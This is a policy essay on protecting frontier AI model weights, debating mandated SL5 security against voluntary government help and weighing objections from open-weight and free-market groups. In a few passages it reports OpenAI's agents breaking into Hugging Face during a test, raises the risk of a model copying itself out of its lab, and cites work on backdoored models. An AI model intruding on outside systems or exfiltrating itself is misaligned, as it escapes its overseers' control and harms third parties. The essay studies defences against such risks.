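Researchers outside the companies paid more attention to security. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) highlighted the Plan's emphasis on physical and cyber security for frontier labs, and thought the labs were not yet equipped to protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found the security provisions promising and said it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI and then lose the investment to theft or sabotage.

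### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the companies moved towards more government involvement, though mostly concerning their models' capabilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI would evaluate their models before release and do research on AI security, and it had renegotiated its older partnerships to match the Action Plan. The agreements were close to the voluntary arrangement OpenAI had proposed, but lacked its liability protection.

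On 5 May, SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the deals to worries that had grown since Anthropic's partial release of Claude Mythos. The tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The government can use the results to estimate how much damage a stolen model might do, which would help it decide which labs most need protection.

Microsoft (2026) adopted much of Meta's argument in an August letter on open-weight models. It argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them creates a small number of single points of failure. This argument has some merit, because anyone who steals one of those models gains a capability that most defenders lack. But it supports making defensive tools widely available at least as well as it supports publishing the most dangerous models. Microsoft's cloud business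 can also earn money from both open and closed models, so the position poses little risk to its revenue.

OpenAI changed its position the most. In September 2026, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national AI safety rules, eighteen months after asking for a purely voluntary scheme. The timing suggests that one reason was a test in July, when its own agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the same month, it also signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls.

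A developer can support mandatory safety rules without supporting a mandate to prevent theft. In the Hugging Face incident the models were the intruders, so a law written in response would mainly require labs to contain their own systems. Some containment measures, such as isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, would also make weights harder to steal. But a lab could contain its models and still employ an engineer who sells the weights to a foreign intelligence service.

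In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argued for federal help with security, much as it had in March 2025. OpenAI now wants binding rules of some kind, but that does not mean it supports binding security levels.

Anthropic's change is easier to connect to theft, the first incident listed in its June 2026 framework. In March 2025 it had asked only for voluntary help and purchasing incentives on lab security. Defining theft as an incident would not require labs to prevent it, however, and a duty to report would apply only after someone noticed that the weights had been stolen.

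## The case for public money and expertise without compulsion

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI asked the government for clearances and intelligence about spies. Researchers outside the companies made a broader case for the same kind of help, arguing that SL5 depends on technology that nobody has finished building and on vetting powers and secret intelligence that companies can't get. They concluded that government should develop and share these things and let firms decide whether to use them.

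### Nevo's five-part plan

The most detailed version is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Nevo wrote in 2025 for the Institute for Progress, a Washington innovation policy think tank. He wants the United States to spend two or three years preparing the tools for SL5 without obliging anyone to use them, an aim he calls "optionality". If a lab then trained a model that was extremely important for national security, its owner could protect it quickly, which he thinks would take years without the preparation. He argues that preparing the tools doesn't slow down AI research, because labs can choose not to use them.

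The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work, although Nevo thinks each part is worth doing on its own.

| Part | What government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Release anti-tamper technology, fund new secure components, map the supply chain | Commerce Department, National Science Foundation, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
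| Software | Help labs audit their code, fund tools that rewrite insecure programs | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Personnel | Design screening for lab staff, advise on access controls | CISA, with the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency and CAISI |
| Facilities | Study, prototype and then build SL5 data centres | Defense or Energy Department |
| Support for all of these | Attack labs as a foreign state would, share intelligence | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

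The US government has technology that makes electronics hard to tamper with and stops them from leaking information through stray radio signals, but it has not shared all of it. Nevo wants agencies to license or release this technology and to pay for firms to build it into ordinary hardware. Where the technology doesn't exist yet, he wants government to fund research at least until a component works in a realistic test. He also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, like the one the United States keeps for oil.

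A leading lab's software is hard to secure because it can run to billions of lines of code. The NSA would teach labs its methods for finding weaknesses in source code and finished programs. DARPA would extend a programme that translates software from C, an old and error-prone language, into a safer one. It would also make formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, usable by non-experts. The Institute for Progress (2025), in its own filing to the 2025 consultation, noted that verifying one small operating system core had taken five years.

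The need for government is clearest in vetting personnel, since a private employer can't search intelligence files and state law can restrict the checks it can make. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that under a California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must disclose the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told senators that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give a suspected agent the report on him. If the government did the checking, it could keep the file and advise the lab whether to give the person access. A June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with vetting among the things agencies could offer to willing AI companies.

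Nevo accepts that screening might require exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. But the Commission requires nuclear plants to screen their workers, so it is a better precedent for a mandate than for a service that labs can decline.

The facilities would cost the most. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. These would handle sensitive government work and provide emergency protection for a model found to need it only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, costing "tens of billions". Nevo gives no total budget for the plan. The government would own the large sites and run them through public-private partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. This resembles part of the national project Harris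 and Harris wanted, except that a lab could stay out.

Two or three years is also much less than the roughly five that RAND estimated for SL5 in a 2024 study led by Nevo. The two estimates are compatible if the sprint only has to produce designs, tested parts and pilot sites, with the large data centres following later.

The last part would expose labs to attacks they can't buy from a commercial testing firm. Every quarter, government hackers would attack strategically important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. Nevo wants the exercises to include "mandating rapid remediation of critical findings", which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. A lab could agree beforehand to fix whatever the hackers found, but somebody would have to decide what happens if it doesn't.

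### The SL5 Task Force

A private group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working towards the same option since March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner set it up at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that Reiner runs, and it grew from about 40 participants to more than 100. Thiergart has since left IST to run Security Level 5, a separate security lab that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme.

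The group's main publication is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026. It adapts 43 controls from NIST's catalogue of security measures to SL5, and it covers only what a lab has to start on years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The Task Force has also published a five-tier clearance scheme for AI labs and a free tool for exploring the Pentagon security rules that SL5 builds on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

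A lab that followed the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, it would keep the machines that hold the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. It would use encrypted disks to move anything too large to send under that limit. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, points out that thieves can also steal weights through the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines, so a limit has to cover those too.

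Researchers couldn't write and try out code inside an enclave, because every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature first. They and the AI models working for them would run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Rooms would normally have no windows or wireless devices, and two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present. Labs that spread training across several sites might have to stop. For one kind of training, the Task Force speculates that labs could instead carry the updates between sites once a day on physical media.

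The draft assumes that the lab gets more value from using its best models for its own research than from selling access to them. This avoids RAND's objection that a system that answers customers over the internet can't reach SL5, but it also means that a lab would have to keep its most valuable model from customers or accept weaker protection. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart listed whether labs could keep running models for users at SL5 as an open question.

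She also argued that labs can't simply copy the government's methods, because official clearances take too long for the AI industry, strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert. Many of them aren't American citizens. The Task Force therefore designed a private equivalent of clearances, with a long disclosure form modelled on the one for clearance applicants. Its members doubt that this is enough, and write that labs may need government involvement, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law, to vet people well enough for SL5.

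Chip security is another gap. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections depend on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to get around them. Commercial chipmakers also don't usually design against attackers with physical access to the chip. Labs that want stronger protection have to ask for it while manufacturers are still designing the chips, years before delivery.

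Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Task Force. IST's other donors in 2025 included Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, though its annual report doesn't connect their gifts to this project.

None of the draft's six authors worked on that study, whereas Nevo was its lead author. The draft uses the study's levels, attacker descriptions and budget figures. It thanks two people from Irregular, the firm of RAND co-author Dan Lahav, along with OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and notes that this doesn't imply endorsement. The Task Force's work is useful evidence about what SL5 would involve, but because it started from RAND's definitions, it doesn't independently confirm that RAND described the attackers correctly.

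### Who in government would help

Nevo's plan involves about a dozen agencies, so a lab that wanted help might not know which one to contact. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written before the AI Action Plan, suggested designating AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for supporting it. The Energy Department already does something similar for electricity companies, giving them information about cyber threats through one of its programmes.

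The article focuses on models that labs use internally and haven't released. These are more advanced than any public model, and the article warns that Chinese hackers might learn more about them than American officials know. It therefore proposes that officials first find out what the labs have. Intelligence agencies would then give labs classified and unclassified briefings on the states targeting them, and CISA, the NSA and the FBI would publish and update voluntary guidelines for protecting internal models.

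The article models these guidelines on the federal guidance on laboratory biosafety. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the biosafety guidance owes part of its effectiveness to a law that requires American labs handling the most dangerous germs to register with the government and follow security rules.

Other proposals call for voluntary standards more directly. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about hidden backdoors and models that secretly serve someone other than their users, recommends that NIST and CAISI write standards based on the SL scale, arguing that this would give labs clear guidance "without imposing rigid mandates". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that labs and data centre operators currently have to treat AI sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. A lab willing to spend money on security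 can still waste it if nobody has worked out what it should buy.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported in June that data centres still had no sector designation, and that no federal agency was responsible for analysing new risks to them and coordinating with the industry. NIST did publish a first draft on AI data centre security in July 2026, which the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connected to the AI Action Plan.

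### Reactions to the Action Plan

Supporters of partnership liked the Plan but wanted its protections extended to private labs. Two days after it came out, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) welcomed the planned standards for military and intelligence data centres, and added that private labs "also need such protections". IST also complained that the Plan ignored the possibility of AGI, and saw a tension between guarding American AI and encouraging developers to publish model weights that Chinese labs can download.

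IAPS published separate comments from its researchers, several of whom wanted details. Christopher Covino asked for a federal programme to share threat information, specialist teams to test labs' defences, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence. He also wanted clear roles for CISA and the NSA. He thought the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to develop a strategy for helping industry, could be useful.

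His colleague Bill Anderson-Samways went further than voluntary help where the government is the customer. He thought contractors should have to use the new secure data centres to train, fine-tune and run their AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Including training and fine-tuning is sensible, because a model trained on a poorly protected cluster could already carry a backdoor by the time it reached a secure one.

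The researchers worried most about whether government could deliver. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders issued with the Plan all promoted and accelerated AI, and none dealt with security. Agencies that had lost staff and money would have to choose what to do first. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the Plan, but no law had established CAISI permanently and it needed more resources. People often raise this objection to mandates, arguing that officials won't know enough to write good rules. It applies equally to partnership, because a government that can't hire enough experts to inspect labs will also struggle to find experts to lend to the labs.

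### Why would a firm use the tools?

SL5 would make a lab's work slower and more expensive. Nevo, one of the advocates of this approach, says labs would avoid it because of competition and because they don't bear the harm to outsiders, as supporters of mandates also argue. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. He also points to the labs' published plans as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

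Public money can solve part of this problem. For the hypothetical lab, a $300 million security programme would prevent $100 million in expected losses to itself and $1 billion to society. If government develops $220 million worth of the programme and gives it away, the lab pays only $80 million, which is less than the losses it avoids, so the programme becomes worth buying. The same reasoning applies to threat intelligence, software audits and staff screening, which cost a lot to create but little for another lab to use.

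Public support works much less well when security measures slow research. Researchers who have to wait for signatures before running code near the weights, or who can't train across several sites, lose time no matter who paid for the equipment. In a close race, a lab may care more about a lost month than about $80 million. Free tools will therefore probably get labs to adopt the less disruptive measures, up to perhaps SL3 and parts of SL4, but much of what distinguishes SL5 is the inconvenience to researchers.

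Nevo can reply that he never promised adoption would stay voluntary, since he writes that it "could be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily in the future", depending on need. His position is consistent, but it leaves the argument about mandates for later. Someone who wants a law requiring SL5 could support nearly everything in his plan, because such a law makes little sense until somebody can build SL5.

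Keeping the option open also costs money. The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and its members stress that labs can't add the slowest parts at short notice. A lab would have to pay for shielded rooms and negotiate over chip designs years before it knew whether it needed them. Nevo would largely solve this problem by having government build the expensive sites. The Task Force has no budget to build them, so its plan depends on labs spending heavily on a precaution that their competitors can skip.

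Rewards are a better answer. Thiergart suggested in *Security* that government could offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. The Institute for Progress developed a version of this in its filing, proposing "Special Compute Zones" where government would offer fast permits and help financing power plants so that companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would have to make security commitments. The aim was to make defences against foreign states "a sensible commercial decision". The Institute thought existing federal standards were incomplete, so officials would also help companies directly with design, staff screening and break-in tests. It also wanted the Pentagon to build a pilot SL4 cluster, since no AI training centre had reached that level as of March 2025.

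Labs badly need electricity, so this offer would be hard to refuse, and a lab that accepted it would gain speed to make up for what it lost to security. But the help would no longer be unconditional. The commitments would bind a company once it had built its data centre in the zone, much as procurement rules bind a supplier, though a company that found power elsewhere could still ignore them. The government would also have to refuse fast permits to labs with poor security, which is difficult for an administration that wants data centres built as quickly as possible.

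The Task Force also argues that labs will come to want SL5 for their own reasons. A lab whose models do most of its research has far more to lose from theft or sabotage, and Thiergart thinks sabotage at that point could put a country permanently behind. SL5 would also help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the lab, a risk that labs took more seriously after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These incentives make it more plausible that a lab would choose SL5, but a lab about to automate its research is also in the most intense part of the race, when delays hurt it most.

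The timing is also a problem. The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. IST's own account, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, acknowledges that on the current path SL5 will probably not be ready when automated researchers arrive.

Labs' security staff seem more enthusiastic about stronger security than their employers' plans suggest. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, one lab's security chief encouraged the Task Force to keep pressing for higher standards. This may mean some security staff want outside support for arguments they are losing at work, and a public standard would give them something to cite in budget meetings.

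Without passing a law, government can also make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse. De Mooy wrote in Tech Policy Press that labs were probably giving the government access to models before release because resisting would be worse for them than complying. Officials had published no criteria, and the arrangement relied on pressure and had no legal basis. If government encouraged SL5 in the same way, labs might well adopt it, but they would be following unwritten rules that they couldn't challenge in court.

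## The case against government-mandated lab security

The best-known opponents of AI regulation have written little about espionage. They mostly object to rules meant to stop AI from harming people. Someone can oppose those rules and still want labs to protect their model weights from theft, so an essay against licensing or safety testing is poor evidence that its author would oppose a security mandate. But legislators considering a mandate will hear the same arguments, and some of them apply to security too.

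### Andreessen on Swiss cheese

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. According to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he wants open markets rather than regulation to shape AI, and thinks fears of an existential catastrophe are misplaced. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, described the essay as an attack on "doomers". The essay's argument is about AI regulation in general.

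Marc Andreessen raised the risk of espionage in March 2024, during an online argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen called American labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized". *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he then clarified that he didn't want the government to intervene. He was mocking closed development and people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

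Aschenbrenner quoted Andreessen three months later as evidence that labs leak easily. Both men believe this, but Aschenbrenner concludes that the government has to take charge. Andreessen seems to think that conclusion is so absurd that it must rest on an earlier mistake, either treating AGI like a nuclear bomb or keeping it secret in the first place. More evidence that labs are easy to rob therefore won't persuade him to support a mandate, because he already believes they are.

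### Punishing thieves instead

In its submission to the 2025 consultation, a16z wanted government to regulate harms rather than the development of models. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, compare AI to computers. The law doesn't regulate how people build computers, but it does punish people who use them to hurt others. They wanted officials to enforce existing laws and fill any gaps. Their summary of the submission doesn't mention theft from labs.

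Punishing the criminal works well when he is within reach, such as a fraudster in Ohio who uses a chatbot to write his emails. It works badly against a hacker in a foreign intelligence service, who has already broken American law and will probably never be tried in the United States. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, the FBI was once opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, but an indictment usually comes after the spy has got in. A supporter of mandates can also argue that a careless lab is itself causing harm, like a company that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how dangerous the model is, and Andreessen would disagree with the supporter about that.

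### Rules that only the biggest labs can afford

Ramaswamy and his colleagues argue that complicated rules favour large companies, because a start-up may not have a single lawyer on staff. Several free-market groups made similar arguments to the consultation. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, warns that compliance costs would deter new companies and investment. In *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), Chilson and Smith fear that lawsuits against model developers would entrench the large firms that can afford them. They wrote for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, but gave the views as their own. In its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), Alliance for the Future, which wants AI development to speed up, accuses some companies of promoting speculative dangers to get rules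 that hurt their competitors.

These submissions are all about AI regulation in general, and they aren't very independent of one another. Chilson and Smith cite a16z, and R Street Institute quotes "a leading venture capital firm" on what regulation would do to "Little Tech", a16z's name for start-ups.

None of them applies the argument to lab security, but it extends there easily, because much of the cost of security doesn't depend on the size of the lab. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law requires a security programme costing $300 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would pay an extra 3%. A newcomer that spends $600 million would pay an extra 50%, and might sell itself to the larger company or never enter the market. The country could then end up with three well-guarded labs instead of eight less secure ones, which would be a drawback for anyone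 who worries about concentrated power.

Supporters usually answer that a mandate would apply only to the largest developers. SB 1047 set its thresholds so high that a start-up without a lawyer would have fallen far below them. This answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for the newcomer in the example, which wants to train a frontier model. Public funding is a better answer for that company, because a smaller lab has less to pay for if the government develops the tools and builds some of the facilities, as Nevo proposes.

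A harsher answer is that a small lab with an excellent model is as attractive to spies as a large one, and probably easier to steal from. If a lab can't afford to guard a model that could help someone shut down hospitals, that is a reason for the lab not to have it.

The charge that big labs want regulation to keep out competitors fits security mandates poorly, at least in early 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped short of asking for a legal duty to protect weights. There is some evidence of lobbying against open models. Lawfare cites one unnamed Axios source "close to the Trump administration", who said that leading labs or their allies ask the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. Even if the source is right, labs have a less obvious reason to want security mandates. A ban on free alternatives would help a lab that sells access to its model,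 but a law that makes the lab spend more on security would help it only if it hurt competitors more.

### Secrets that don't stay secret

In April 2026 a16z promoted an interview with its co-founder Ben Horowitz by claiming that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". According to a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the Biden administration "played Manhattan Project with closed models" and locked American innovation behind walls while Chinese developers won over the world's open-source programmers. This is publicity copy, not a transcript, so Horowitz may have put it more carefully, but it is one of the few statements from this camp directly about keeping secrets in labs.

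The copy offers no evidence that Chinese employees leaked anything, and nationality is a poor predictor of who will. A better argument is that secrecy is certain to slow research but may not stop spies. When labs stop publishing, researchers at one lab repeat experiments that another has already tried. If spies get the results anyway, secrecy keeps the results only from other Americans. Aschenbrenner's case for accepting a 10% slowdown assumes that the security works, and if it doesn't, the slowdown brings no benefit.

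A rival may also discover a secret training method independently, after which the method is no longer worth protecting. R Street Institute made a similar point about export controls on chips, not espionage, quoting the view that public policy "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers".

Aschenbrenner replies that without secrecy, Americans are paying for China's research. He wrote in Situational Awareness that, on the current course, labs in San Francisco and London would in effect be China's leading AGI labs, and that trillions of dollars of investment wouldn't matter if China could copy the result.

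The first of two better replies is that "delusion" is probably too strong. If Chinese labs could get whatever they wanted from inside Anthropic, they would have little reason to distil Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says they did. This suggests that some secrets are still hard to get, though it isn't proof, since an intelligence service might steal a model and not share it with every Chinese company.

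The argument also applies mostly to algorithmic insights. A rule that keeps a model's weights, a multi-terabyte file, on a few machines doesn't stop researchers from discussing a training method or publishing it. Strict rules would slow down researchers who need to work with the weights directly, but a mandate limited to weights avoids most of the objection, which applies much more strongly to a mandate that also covers conversations, travel and publications.

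### Why guard a model when others are free?

Support for open weights extends well beyond the free-market camp. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that both companies and universities praised open-source AI in the consultation. According to Just Security, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that restricting open models at that point would not improve public safety or help national security. It wanted voluntary standards for using them safely. The model-sharing company Hugging Face told the government that open systems help AI meet "the highest standards of security", according to its summary of the filing, *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). Meta (2024) told NTIA that open source was the foundation of American technological leadership.

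Two objections to guarding weights follow fairly naturally from what these groups say, though none of the groups argued that labs should leave private weights unprotected.

One argument against mandated security is that guarding models is pointless, because a spy has no reason to steal a model if he can download one that is just as good. The other is that guarding them is harmful, because a country that locks its models away leaves the rest of the world to use someone else's. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that open Chinese models made up as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The 30% figure comes from a16z's own study with OpenRouter, a service developers use to access many different models, so it may not hold for people who just use ChatGPT. The Alliance for the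 Future adds that Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions the way the Chinese Communist Party would like.

These are good reasons not to ban open models, but a security mandate could apply only to weights that a developer has chosen to keep private. CNAS, which wanted much stronger security at labs, also wanted the United States to stay at the frontier of open models. It proposed that Americans release modified versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed, according to Just Security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan likewise supports both open models and the protection of private ones.

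Whether guarding the best private models is pointless depends on how far open models lag behind them. Withers (2024), a researcher at CNAS, told NTIA that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag. Two years later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model good enough to alarm American labs. OpenAI's Dean Ball doubted that distillation could explain its performance, according to Lawfare. But Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models, so a thief would still have gained something by stealing one.

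A thief would gain more from the unreleased internal models that a Cipher Brief article says the government should help protect, because an open model that matches last year's best product is no substitute for one still in testing. The same article notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, which is a drawback of publishing them even if publication is worthwhile overall.

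Supporters of open weights could make a stronger objection than the ones in their filings. If the law requires developers to guard only unpublished weights, a newcomer that can't afford $300 million of security could avoid the requirement by publishing its model. To close that loophole, legislators would have to restrict the publication of the most dangerous models, which is what these supporters fear.

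Governments would also have to decide which models count as published. R Street Institute told NTIA that open and closed models lie on a continuum, and a developer that shares its weights with fifty universities falls somewhere in the middle. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) went further, arguing that the difference between open and closed models should not lead to different legal obligations. The comment was about the risks of open models, not theft, but no security mandate could follow that principle, because a developer cannot secure weights it has already published.

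The fear that one restriction will lead to another is reasonable. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported in August 2026 that the White House planned to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once they matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A year earlier, the same administration had made open models a national priority.

### Security powers as a means of control

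Andreessen's phrase "AI authoritarians" expresses a worry shared by many opponents of regulation, that officials who get power over AI for one reason will use it for others. Chilson and Smith proposed a "right to compute" law, which would let government restrict private people's lawful use of computers only if it showed that the restriction was necessary and tailored it narrowly to a compelling interest. They also thought that standard-setting bodies lose their standing when they make controversial decisions that belong to elected officials. Both points concern AI regulation in general, but a security mandate could create the kind of power Chilson and Smith want to limit, because inspectors would have access to labs, would know how their systems worked, and might have a say in who could work there.

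The best evidence for this worry is the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, which used export law, meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, to settle a dispute about one model's safeguards. If a lab needed a yearly security certificate to keep operating, and its chief executive criticised the president a month before the renewal, the agency could retaliate by delaying the certificate without having to refuse it.

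An employee of Andreessen's own firm has made one of the better replies. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the government over whether to give the armed forces unconditional access to its models. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, asked readers to imagine that a private company called McBombalds had built the atomic bomb and would sell it to President Truman only with a switch that disarmed it near cities. He argued that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, somebody will control it, and anyone who doesn't want the elected government to do so has to explain why a company should. He was writing about military use and only for himself, so this doesn't commit a16z to any position on lab security. Andreessen can also reject the argument's premise by denying that AI is like the bomb.

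A stronger reply to opponents is that the government already has this influence without a mandate, as De Mooy's account of informal pre-release testing suggests. A statute would at least define what the government may ask for, and a lab could sue the agency if it asked for more. Congress could limit inspectors to examining how a lab protects its weights, forbid them to pass on anything else they learn, and keep them out of any agency that judges models' outputs. A future administration might ignore those limits, but it might just as easily abuse the powers the government already has.

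Staff vetting is the hardest part of a security mandate to defend. If officials can remove a researcher on the basis of a secret file, they have much more power over the lab than they would get from checking how it encrypts its disks, and the researcher may never find out why she lost her job. Someone who otherwise supports a mandate could reasonably want the government to advise on staff and leave the decision to the lab.

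### Help that free-market groups welcome

Opponents of mandates can still support other government involvement in security. R Street Institute (2025) sent the consultation a second filing, from its cybersecurity team, that called for a "security-first approach". The team wanted NIST and CISA to publish voluntary guidance, with different frameworks for industries such as energy and finance. Developers of open models would get a checklist instead of licences or certification. The team also suggested that the Defense Department and the NSA expand their offensive cyber capabilities to deter attackers, which would protect companies without imposing requirements on them. The filing mostly covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, and doesn't discuss the theft of model weights.

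R Street does support one security mandate. Its team wanted a federal privacy law to include data security requirements, because some companies probably guard sensitive data inadequately and China has an interest in stealing it. The argument for requiring labs to protect their weights is very similar. But a free-market group like R Street could still oppose that requirement, because a lab's weights are its own property, while personal data is about other people. Supporters of mandates think a stolen model also hurts other people, and if they are right, the difference is small.

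R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also supports much of the plan, and praises the administration for treating cybersecurity as essential to "protecting our breakthroughs". It welcomes the planned centre for sharing information about AI threats, and close coordination with frontier developers to assess dangers, including weaknesses in their models. It also approves of keeping equipment from hostile countries out of the infrastructure that AI runs on, which is a prohibition rather than an offer of help. It says little about how a lab should protect its weights, so it supports the partnership position in general more than any particular protection against spies.

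Ramaswamy and colleagues did ask for public help, but for purposes unrelated to security. They wanted a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and tools for testing models. The firm has since gone a little further by signing NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, along with IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The signatories accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns", but wanted targeted legal and commercial measures rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques that AI developers need. They seem to have had distillation in mind, which is hard to restrict because a legitimate developer and a thief may use the same method. A law on how labs store their weights wouldn't have that problem, but the signatories didn't say whether they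 would accept one.

### The White House against binding rules

The Trump administration took up several of these arguments early. In January 2025, three days after his inauguration, President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to NITRD, the order also called for the plan that the White House then consulted the public on.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI "will not be won by hand wringing about safety". He also argued that restricting AI's development at that point would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a very promising technology. He objected to restrictions on building AI but took theft seriously, saying in the same speech that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and promising to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse. The R Street Institute also read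 him as objecting to excessive caution, and thought good security would make American AI more trustworthy. The Action Plan later partly followed up on his promise by offering labs help against hackers and insiders.

Trump also signed an executive order pressing states to drop their own efforts to regulate AI, and a16z proposed federal laws that began with child protection and national security, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*.

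The similarity between the firm's views and the administration's isn't surprising. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials regularly call a16z before any other outsider when they consider moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. Their contact is Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington and one of the three people who wrote up its consultation submission. This doesn't show who persuaded whom, since Vance made his speech a month before a16z filed.

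By the summer of 2026, the administration's actions no longer matched its speeches very well. It had forced Anthropic to cut off users at very short notice and was reportedly preparing to extend its framework to open models. But in September it chose a voluntary accord to get commitments from the whole industry. The White House seems less opposed to compelling a lab than to committing to a standing rule about when it will do so. That may be the worst arrangement for a company deciding whether to build an expensive secure data centre, because the company can't count on being left alone or find out in advance what the government will want.

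## How the stated reason moved from catastrophe to competition with China

The Trump administration wanted to protect American AI from theft mainly because theft might help China catch up. Two years earlier, most people who asked for better lab security had argued that a stolen model might help someone kill large numbers of people. The advice changed much less than the reason for it, but the reason affects what a lab has to protect and from whom.

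### The same advice with a different reason

In 2023 and 2024, Matheny feared cyber weapons and bioweapons, Gladstone AI compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction, and SB 1047 tied theft to mass casualties and similar damage. China was already part of the argument, since Matheny expected the thief to steal from the United States. By June 2024, Aschenbrenner's argument focused mainly on China.

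Anthropic allows the closest comparison because it asked the US government for better lab security in both periods. On 25 July 2023, the day it published *Frontier Model Security*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the senators to concentrate on the next two to three years. He said Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Models at the time could fill in, unreliably, some of the difficult steps that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that later models would fill in all of them if developers didn't add safeguards.

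Amodei warned that even if responsible labs added them, bad actors could steal a model from a company's servers. He therefore thought labs "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when storing their models. This proposed mandate went further than Anthropic's post of the same day, which suggested starting with voluntary measures.

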